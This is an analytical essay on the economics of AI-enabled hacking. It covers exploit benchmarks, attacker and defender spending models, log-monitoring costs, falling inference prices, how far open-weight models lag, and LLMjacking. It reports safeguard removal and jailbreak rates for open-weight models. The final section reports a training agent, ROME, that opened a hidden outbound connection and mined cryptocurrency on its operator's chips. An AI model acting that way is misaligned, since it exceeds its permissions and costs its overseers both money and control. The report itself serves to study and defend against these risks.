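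Who is right in this disagreement depends on whether a single run has any chance of finding a given flaw. If it has even a small chance, enough runs will find the flaw and Breunig is right. Otherwise, more runs won't help.

The evidence on weak models favours antirez. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, gives a model one of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asks it to build an attack step by step. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model had the same 300 turns, and that in one version extra prompts told models to continue if they stopped early. Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model gained full control, which it did twice using a proprietary agent program.

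The weaker models, Haiku, Kimi, MiniMax and GLM, also mostly stopped at the same step of the attack, while Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini got past it and stopped at the next. This pattern is consistent with a ceiling on ability but doesn't prove one, because 300 turns is a modest limit and the test gives the model the flaw instead of making it search.

But the ceiling doesn't depend on the model alone. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that a good agent program closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Opus on harder targets. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more scaffolding. An attacker can therefore make up for a weaker model with engineering skill, at least on some targets.

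An attacker can also wait for a public model to approach the capability of a restricted one. Crosley reports that GLM-5.3, whose parameters became public at the end of August, built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, under restricted release since April, did so in 56.

When both sides have a model that can find the flaw, spending matters, though the defender doesn't need to match the attacker token for token. Suppose each run has an independent probability *s* of finding a particular flaw. The defender makes *D* runs before release and fixes whatever turns up, and then the attacker makes *A* runs. The attacker gets the flaw only if all the defender's runs miss it and at least one of his own finds it, which has probability

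(1 − *s*)ᴰ × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴬ]

| Chance of finding the flaw per run | Defender's runs | Attacker succeeds with 100 runs | Attacker succeeds with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 1% | 300 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 7% | 47% |

For the easier flaw, a defender who makes 300 runs is fairly safe even from an attacker who makes 1,000, because the defender has probably found and fixed it first. For the rarer flaw, the bigger spender has the advantage, as Breunig says. Spending doesn't help a defender whose model can't find a flaw that the attacker's model can.

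Real software has many flaws, and an attacker needs only one. If he has a 5 percent chance of finding each of 20 independent flaws, he has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Defenders still gain a large advantage by searching first. According to Anthropic, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became public.

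### Defenders also earn less and have more to pay for

Even if both sides pay the same price for a search, they may not get the same reward. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an agent that finds and exploits flaws in smart contracts, and then modelled a race between a thief and an honest bounty hunter who both use it. A fraction *ρ* of contracts contain an exploitable flaw worth *V*, each scan costs *c*, and each side has an even chance of finding a flaw first. The thief takes everything, while the hunter receives a bounty, a fraction *b* of the value. Their expected profits per scan are

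thief: *ρV*/2 − *c*

bounty hunter: *ρbV*/2 − *c*

If a scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is flawed and the bounty is 10 percent of the flaw's value, a thief breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000 and a bounty hunter when it is worth $60,000. If only one contract in 100,000 is flawed, the thresholds rise to $600,000 and $6 million. The gap widens as both reinvest their earnings, because a $100,000 flaw pays for about 33,000 more scans by the thief but only about 3,300 by the hunter.

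These thresholds are probably too low. Runs with the strongest model, OpenAI's o3-pro, cost $3.59 on average, which would raise the thresholds to about $7,200 and $72,000. The calculation also assumes that one of the two sides always finds the flaw, but o3-pro succeeded in only 54 percent of runs on contracts known to have one. It leaves out the cost of hardware and of the time people spend checking results. The assumed rate of flaws is realistic, however, since Xiao and colleagues found exploitable flaws in about one contract in 1,400.

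The tenfold disadvantage comes entirely from the size of the bounty, and it doesn't apply to the contract's owner, who stands to lose the full value and can scan before release, when there are no rivals. On the same assumptions, scanning pays for an owner with as little as $3,000 at risk, half the thief's threshold. The owner's advantage shrinks with delay. Gervais and Zhou estimate that o3-pro had a 46.5 percent chance of producing an exploit before the historical attack if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, and 21 percent if it started a week later.

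An owner has to fix a flaw as well as find it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best score was 43.7 percent for exploiting contracts and 23.4 percent for repairing them. Someone also has to separate real flaws from false alarms. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents caused 759 software crashes and manual checking confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about 84 crashes to examine for each vulnerability. An attacker can often skip this checking, because successfully taking the money shows that the flaw is real.

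The cost of a search depends heavily on how much code the defender has. AISI tested a copy of its own research platform, and one model found a five-step attack route for less than £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000, but Crosley notes that AISI's most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise. SecurityWeek's *The AI Token Costs That Can Break Cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by a marketing executive at a security company, reports that Palo Alto Networks spent more than $1 million on tokens when it tested its own source code with Mythos Preview. The test found more than two dozen critical vulnerabilities, at roughly $40,000 each.

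Defenders can share some of this cost. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, observes that tokens spent on securing an open-source library benefit everyone who uses it. If 1,000 companies each contribute $1,000, they can fund a million-dollar search that few of them could afford alone. Breunig makes the same point but adds that a popular library is a more valuable target, so attackers will also spend more on it. Sharing the cost also gives each company a reason to let the others pay.

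### Reading every log can cost more than the network is worth

A defender who wants to catch an intruder in the act faces a different bill. Computers on a company network constantly record logins, connections and programs starting, and the obvious way to use a language model is to have it read everything. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, calculated what this would cost on a test network that produced 167 log entries a second, at about 1,400 tokens each:

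167 × 1,400 ≈ 234,000 tokens a second

That comes to about 7.4 trillion tokens a year. At $5 per million input tokens, processing them with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost $37 million, for a network of only ten office computers and six industrial controllers. Caching wouldn't help much, because nearly every entry is new.

None of the tested models could keep up with the logs. Opus 4.7 was the fastest, at 63,000 tokens a second, but it would have needed about half an hour to read the logs from an eight-minute attack.

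BlueSTAR therefore uses ordinary software to pick out suspicious events and group them by the account or machine responsible. Once a minute, the model receives a summary of about 625 tokens and writes about 31. This reduces the yearly cost of using Opus 4.7 to about $2,000, excluding the detection software.

The filtered version also proposed better actions. When GPT-4o mini read the raw logs, only 18 of its 469 proposed actions were correct, and 313 would have cut off the defender's own machine. With summaries, all four proposed actions were correct. However, the model receives only what the filter passes on, so it can't detect an intruder the filter misses.

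Investigating an alert costs more than classifying it. SecurityWeek estimates that a simple classification uses about 1,000 tokens, a guided investigation 20,000 to 50,000, and a complex investigation by an agent millions. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's input price of $3 per million tokens, these cost about 0.3 cents, 6 to 15 cents, and several dollars. A company with thousands of alerts a day could afford to classify them all, but it would have to choose which ones an agent investigates. An attacker who can set off false alarms cheaply can use up the company's budget for investigations.

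### What an attacker still pays when tokens are nearly free

If *c* falls to zero, an attack still has to satisfy *pV* > *k* + *qF*. Cheap inference can lower some of these other costs, but it doesn't remove them all.

Attackers now need to spend little to get a model that will cooperate. Anthropic estimated that a team that had never removed a model's safeguards before spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's, and that an experienced team would spend about $1,200. Most attackers don't need to spend even that, because developers published versions without safeguards within days of the model's release. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight models and ready-made agent programs, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

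Access to the victim is harder to get for free. AISI's ranges start after the attacker is inside the network, so the $85 run excludes the cost of getting in. An attacker can buy a working login from another criminal or trick an employee into giving one up. Agents may make tricking employees cheaper, but the attacker pays for access again with each new victim. If access costs $500 per company and one attempt in 100 succeeds, the attacker spends $50,000 on access for each success, even if tokens are free.

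The thief also has to launder the stolen money. If launderers keep a fraction *m*, his gain falls from *V* to (1 − *m*)*V*. In the search of 2,849 contracts, a 6 percent cut would have eliminated the profit. If tokens were free and there were no other costs, any cut below 100 percent would leave a profit, because launderers are paid only when a theft succeeds. Laundering fees alone become a weaker deterrent as inference gets cheaper.

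The risk of arrest depends on when the attack becomes visible. A thief can search smart contracts on a private copy of the blockchain and is exposed only when he takes the money. Against a company network, every attempt leaves traces, so each retry raises the risk even if the tokens cost nothing. How much it raises the risk depends on the monitoring. In AISI's test on its own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced monitor recognised some of it as abnormal.

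If the attacker in the targeted example valued avoiding arrest at $1 million, a 3 percent chance of arrest per attempt would offset his expected gain of $30,000. That would be enough to deter him even if tokens were free and he had no other costs. Attackers in countries that won't prosecute them have little reason to fear arrest, and government hackers have even less.

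## How fast is the cost of a given capability falling?

The attack costs in the previous section reflect prices at one point in time, and most of them will soon be too high. How soon depends on which of three prices is used. The token price is what a provider lists for each token. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price available, at a given date, for a given level of performance. The third is the cost of running the best current model on a hard task. These prices have moved in different directions, and people often mistake one for another.

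The price per token can rise even as the cost of a given result falls. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models at the same score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems. That December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much, but it used so many fewer that the total cost was only about a third of o4-mini's.

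An attacker pays for results, so the fixed-capability price is the one that wears down a price barrier.

### Five to ten times cheaper each year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest collection of such prices in *The Price of Progress*. They recovered token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and always used the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the price of the whole test. By this measure, a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs ten times as many of them.

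The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software). GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ logit(score) + *β*₂*t*

where *t* is time in years and logit(*y*) = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient *β*₁ captures how much more a better score costs on any one day. *β*₂ captures how the price of the same score changes over time. On GPQA Diamond it comes to about −1.67, which means that the price shrinks by a factor of *e*^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

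The main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the rest. These are the yearly factors by which prices fell:

| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% interval | All models | Best-value open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
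| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 | no estimate |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in cost as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The data are worst for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most resembles an attacking agent's work. The interval for its annual factor extends below 1, so the data are compatible with no fall at all.

The last column isolates the effect of better algorithms, defined broadly as everything except cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Hardware of a given performance got about 30 percent cheaper each year, and after removing that effect, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this figure rests on two benchmarks, a small share of open models and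 a short period, but still gives it half the weight in its own estimate of efficiency gains. The rate also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The faster rate is the relevant one for an attacker, who can pick the best-value model.

The rate of decline also varies widely with capability. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, the price of the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year and that of the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. They suggest that developers of strong models may have made more use of distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output, and of designs that activate only part of the model for each token. Each band contains only part of an already small sample, so 31 is a rough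 estimate. Still, attacks that are only just possible today are likely to get cheap fastest, which is bad for defenders.

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that prices were falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Their figures were higher partly because they tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. Their data also started in the early days of the market, when prices may have dropped unusually fast, and included just over a tenth as many models per benchmark. Epoch AI now says its earlier analysis isn't ideal evidence and was probably vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the benchmarks.

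None of this measures hacking directly, but AISI's July cost comparison allows a rough check because it pairs each open-weight model with a similarly capable closed model released a few months earlier. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost 40 percent as much as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which is equivalent to a 15-fold fall in a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 2 percent as much as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and tasks that both models always solve are the easy ones. Still, these results give no reason to think that hacking is getting cheaper more slowly than mathematics.

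### New models do the work, not price cuts

The quality-adjusted price of inference fell about 70 percent a year, or 3.3-fold, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which followed weekly sales on OpenRouter from 2024 to October 2026. The fall came from new models that offered more for the money. The prices of models already on sale did not fall, and the listed prices of closed models changed in only 4.8 percent of months. A defender who watched the price of only one model would therefore see hardly any of the decline.

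*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found the same split in a sample of 56 models sold in 2025. Its quality-adjusted index fell about sevenfold in a year, while an index that compared each model only with itself rose by about 27 percent.

An attacker therefore has to switch models to benefit, but switching takes little work. An OpenRouter customer does it by changing one line of text. Some of the new model's quirks will break his agent program, and he may spend a day or two fixing it.

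### The best model keeps getting more expensive to run

Although each fixed level of performance got cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They explain that if tokens become ten times cheaper but the next small gain in score takes 100 times as many tokens, the new top score costs ten times as much as the last one. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. On the other two benchmarks, spending explained much less of the progress.

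List prices for flagship models show no clear direction either. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts 62 milestone prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers. The price of a token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. For flagship models, a steady decline explained only 3 percent of the variation in prices, mainly because developers introduced reasoning models at a large premium. That premium could disappear quickly. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek released a reasoning model at $0.55. The flagship result also depends partly on how Du defines the tier. A flagship is a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a successor that does the same work for $2 is left out of the flagship trend.

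The philosopher Toby Ord and Epoch AI have debated whether inference will stay expensive. Ord argued that reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Each new ability would then cost more to use, and users would pay that cost every time, whereas a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers. Epoch AI agreed that new abilities cost more at first but doubted that they stay expensive. In its example, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that, if the fastest declines continue. It added that very small models may never make good agents, and that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

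Both can be right, because Ord describes someone who always needs the newest ability, while Epoch AI describes someone who needs the same ability year after year. Which case applies to an attacker depends on the victim. Breaking into a hospital that runs the same unpatched servers for five years gets cheaper every year. But if a company uses the best models to find and fix its own flaws, its attackers may need the best models too.

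A theoretical argument suggests that an attacker on a small budget could eventually run a model nearly as capable as the best available, even as the best models improve. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, modelled a user with a fixed budget per token. When inference becomes ten times cheaper, that user can run a model ten times as large, which corresponds to one trained with 100 times the computation. Since extra training computation brings diminishing improvement, the user's model gradually catches up with the best. However, they give two caveats that apply to hacking agents: the result may not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning or on their own output, and adversarial settings may be an exception.

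### In 2026, tokens got cheaper and chips got more expensive

American companies paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Part of the fall came from price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80 percent cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. The rest came from companies moving to cheaper models, so the price of the same capability fell by less than the average did.

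EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that average model prices fell a further 39 percent that month. Here too, much of the change may reflect a shift towards cheap models from Tencent and DeepSeek. In the same month, rents for three generations of Nvidia's AI chips, the A100, H100 and B200, rose by 4.4, 6.7 and 10.9 percent.

In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the industry's costs exceed what it can charge. If so, investors are subsidizing everyone who buys tokens, including criminals. An attacker who buys tokens gets this discount while the price war lasts, but leaves a record with a provider that can close the account.

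An attacker who rents chips to run an open-weight model avoids that provider but pays rising rental prices. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). By late November, the faster B200 cost $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a server with eight B200s would cost about $76 an hour.

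For a single attack, renting a server compares badly with buying tokens. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2 cost $46, which would rent the server for 36 minutes. To break even, the attacker would have to use 46,000 tokens a second. A provider can approach such speeds by serving many customers at once, which Du notes also lowers the cost per token. One agent working through one network leaves most of the server idle. Renting makes financial sense only for someone who runs many agents at once, and anyone else would be paying extra for privacy.

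Higher rents also don't necessarily stop the price of a fixed capability from falling, because better algorithms reduce the number of chip-hours a job requires. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this number falls by a factor of 3.2 each year. If H100 rents rose for a whole year as fast as they did in November, they would slightly more than double, and the job's cost would still fall by about a third. B200 rents would rise 3.5-fold, and the job would become a little more expensive. One month's rise is a poor guide to a year, but a shortage would have to be extreme, raising rents 3.2-fold in a year, to cancel out the gains from algorithms.

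### How long does a million-dollar barrier last?

Suppose the inference for an attack costs *C*₀ today and that this price shrinks by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, the attack costs

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

If the attacker can afford to spend up to the attack's full value, *V*, the price barrier lasts for

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*V*) / ln *r*

years. Here is what happens to an attack that costs $1,000,000 in inference today and is worth $100,000 to the attacker:

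| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 3 years | Barrier fails after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Lowest GPQA Diamond band | $588,000 | $204,000 | 4.3 years |
| 3.3 times | Zhang and colleagues | $300,000 | $27,000 | 1.9 years |
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | $200,000 | $8,000 | 17 months |
| 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | $100,000 | $1,000 | 12 months |
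| 31 times | Highest GPQA Diamond band | $32,000 | $34 | 8 months |

If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, an attack that is ten times too expensive today becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. A defence that makes an attack ten times more expensive delays it for equally long, after which the defender needs another tenfold increase. Many companies plan to keep their equipment and software for much longer than this delay.

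The exact figures are unreliable. Across the 90 percent interval for GPQA Diamond alone, the million-dollar attack could cost from $650 to $68,000 after three years. The formula also leaves out the attacker's other costs, which will not fall at this rate.

The decline is also uneven. Du measured how much quality a dollar's worth of tokens could buy and found that it rose fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5 percent over the following year. His measure uses token prices, so it would not capture a gain like GPT-5.2's. *The Price of Intelligence* could not establish that either of its two indices moved between January and July 2026. Relying on such a pause is risky for defenders, because the next model release can end it in a day.

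### When the formula fails

A shortage of chips could slow or reverse the decline in cost, as the B200 example suggests, but mainly for large attacks. A thief who needs eight chips for a weekend will probably find them at some price, while someone who wants to run thousands of agents for months competes with the largest technology companies for capacity. However, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

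The formula also means little for a model the attacker isn't allowed to use. Claude Mythos Preview's list price, for example, was irrelevant to anyone outside the organisations Anthropic had selected. For everyone else, the relevant cost was that of getting in through someone with access. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) makes the related point that efficiency gains lower the price of existing abilities for malicious users as well as honest ones, but don't necessarily give anyone the most advanced technology.

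The most dangerous case is a task that no model can yet do at any price, because there is no *C*₀ to start from. When Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, an attempt cost a few hundred dollars by Crosley's estimate. There was no earlier period when a complete takeover was possible but cost $1 million or $100,000, so a defender tracking prices would have had no warning. The length of the tasks that models can complete is a better guide to when another attack will become possible, but it gives only a rough date.

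### Open-weight models set the date

Restricting a model keeps most people from buying its capabilities, but usually only until an open-weight model catches up. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. Five months later, they found strong abilities of the same kind in the open-weight GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests.

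In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4–7 months on hacking, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks and the 7-month figure from AISI's simulated networks. AISI warned that the estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

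In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 7 months, based on an index that combines several hacking benchmarks. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report these scores in *The Epoch Brief* and caution that some rest on only a few tests.

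Epoch AI's lag looks longer than AISI's because the two are measured differently. AISI counts the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI counts back from the date of its analysis, so its figure grows until the next strong open-weight model comes out. GLM-5.3's parameters had been public since the end of August, so the gap between releases is about 4 to 6 months.

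AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a follow-up published in December, finds that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. The model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Open-weight developers therefore took no longer than usual to match the jump that AISI had been unsure about in July.

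| Measured | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 |
| July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 |
| October, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April) | 4 to 6 |
| December, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Mythos 5 (June) | 5 |

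For an attacker without access to the restricted model, the release date of an equally capable open-weight model matters more than the yearly price decline. A price that falls five- to tenfold in a year falls only two- to threefold in six months. The release takes him from no access to access at the ordinary market price, and no developer can later withdraw the copies or raise the price of running them. Epoch AI researchers have already used GLM-5.3 to turn newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

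After a closed model first manages a particular attack, defenders have roughly half a year to prepare before anyone with a few rented chips can try it. Some months later, attackers may not need to rent chips at all. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 analysis which found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems within a year. That analysis did not test hacking. A home computer would also process 100 million tokens very slowly, but an attacker who already owns one would pay only for the electricity.

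## What if the attacker does not pay for the inference?

Inference prices constrain only attackers who pay them, and many don't. In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described criminals who took over other people's accounts with AI providers and ran models at the owners' expense. Sysdig called this LLMjacking. The broader term, stolen inference, also covers intruders who run a model on a victim's machines.

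Someone else can also end up paying without any theft. A misaligned agent spends its operator's money, and an outsider can trick a company's agent into wasting tokens that the company pays for.

### A million dollars of someone else's tokens

Thieves mostly look for API keys, which let a program use a paid service without anyone logging in. They find keys in public code, phish for them or collect them with malware. CyberInsider reports that Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to one cloud service in a single day in July 2024 and estimated that a victim could lose over $100,000 a day.

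The most detailed evidence of losses of that size comes from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which covers cases that Google's security teams investigated. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several cases the intruder switched on AI services the victim had never enabled, so even a company that uses no AI can receive a large AI bill.

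Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, points out that Google doesn't give the number of incidents or a total loss, so we can't infer much about the average from these large cases, which Google chose to publish. Other sources describe smaller victims. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) mentions a software architect who was billed $25,000, and Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico whose AI services usually cost about $180 a month.

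An attacker could do a lot with such sums. The table converts them into attempts on AISI's simulated company network, at the $425 that Crosley's method gives for a 100-million-token run of Mythos Preview:

| Reported theft | Value at list price | Attempts it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Software architect | $25,000 | 59 |
| Developers in Mexico, two days | $82,000 | 193 |
| Google's cases, worst single days | over $100,000 | over 235 |
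| METR, three weeks | $600,000 | 1,412 |
| Google's cases, largest totals | $1 million | 2,353 |

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its first ten attempts, so an attacker should need only a few attempts against an undefended network. Even the smallest of these thefts would have paid for many more than that.

The victims seldom get their money back. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, says victims have very little recourse, and the Mexican developers say Google offered them no adjustment.

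### Stolen tokens at a discount

Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some criminals specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access. The sellers pool stolen keys behind a gateway, a server that passes each customer's requests to the real provider, so many customers can use one hijacked account. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which one account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling slowed it. Many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers.

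According to Unit 42, many of those customers are developers who want cheap access. Much of the stolen inference may therefore do no harm beyond the victim's bill, but some of it is used in attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one intruder in Google's cases ran agents on the stolen access. He also installed a hidden program that queried a language model for the commands needed to carry out the program's instructions, then ran them.

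Resale prices vary widely. The technology site Techzine gives a discount of 40 to 60 percent below retail, while Okta has seen 70 to 90 percent off standard subscriptions. The search of 2,849 smart contracts, which earned $3,694 and barely broke even, shows what such discounts are worth to an attacker with thin margins:

| Discount | Inference cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,476 | $218 |
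| 40% | $2,086 | $1,608 |
| 60% | $1,390 | $2,304 |
| 90% | $348 | $3,346 |

A 40 percent discount on inference makes the mass attack seven times as profitable. The same discount hardly matters in the hypothetical targeted attack, where inference costs $425 and the expected gain is $30,000. Stealing inference therefore helps attackers most in the mass attacks that high inference prices had some chance of stopping.

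A discount also makes an attack affordable sooner. If the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a discount of 40 to 60 percent makes the attack affordable about three to seven months earlier, and a 90 percent discount makes it affordable 12 to 17 months earlier.

One reseller in Google's report advertised unlimited tokens for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a typical legitimate plan, according to Duggan. If the tokens were really unlimited, the buyer would pay nothing for each extra run, and a single long attack could use tokens worth more than the monthly fee.

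An attacker who buys discounted access to a frontier model probably won't get that model on every call. The security company SOCRadar says that resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model in nearly half of calls and record every prompt and response. Weaker models stall on hard targets, so his attack may fail without his knowing why. He also reveals his plans, and any passwords his agent steals, to another criminal.

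### Attacks that pay for themselves

Stolen inference can help an attacker steal more inference. Suppose an attempt to take over an account uses inference worth *c*, and succeeds with probability *p*. Let *L* be the inference that the account provides before its owner closes it. The attacker gains more inference than he uses, on average, when

*pL* > *c*

AISI's long runs on Opus cost $85 each. If an attempt costs the same and a stolen account is worth $25,000, as in the architect's case, the attacker needs one success in 294 attempts to cover the cost. Most stolen accounts are probably worth far less, because only large losses reach the news. If accounts are worth $1,000, the attacker needs one success in 11 attempts. The attacker may also have to share the account with other thieves who found the same key.

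Some attackers already use agents in this way, or come close to it. In May 2026, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers relied heavily on agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems. Google has also described a financially motivated intruder who set up an autonomous attack program on a victim's cloud account. According to Techzine, the campaign took less than six hours to launch and stole thousands of other organisations' login credentials. Neither account shows that an attack covered its own inference costs.

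### Running the model on the victim's machines

An intruder who runs an open-weight model on machines he has broken into needs no AI account. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes this practice to UNC6508, a suspected China-linked espionage group. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reports that the group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America and stayed inside some of their networks for more than a year.

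If an attacker runs a model on hijacked computers, the victim supplies the chips and electricity, and no AI provider can see the prompts or close the account. Spammers shifted their costs onto victims in much the same way when they sent spam from hijacked home computers. But a large model needs much better hardware than spam does, so the attacker has to find a victim with powerful chips to spare. Research organisations are more likely than most to have them.

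The bill may also be easier to miss. An intruder who rents a server with eight B200 chips on the victim's cloud account adds about $1,830 a day at November's prices, less than a fiftieth of the bill on the worst days in Google's cases. If the intruder uses chips that the victim already owns and that would otherwise sit idle, the only extra cost is electricity. The victim's AI spending will look normal, so its best chance of noticing is to monitor what its machines are doing.

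### An agent that used its operator's chips to mine cryptocurrency

Price doesn't deter a misaligned agent either, because its operator pays for the computing power it uses. The best-known example of an agent diverting its operator's resources is ROME, an agent model described in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba.

The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, letting it use tools and run code on cloud servers. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from those servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, and when the team compared the firewall's records with the training logs, they found that the traffic occurred during episodes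 in which ROME was calling tools and running code.

The paper reports two especially serious actions. The agent opened a hidden connection from a training server to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the controls on incoming traffic. It also used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No one had prompted the agent to take either action, and its tasks didn't require them.

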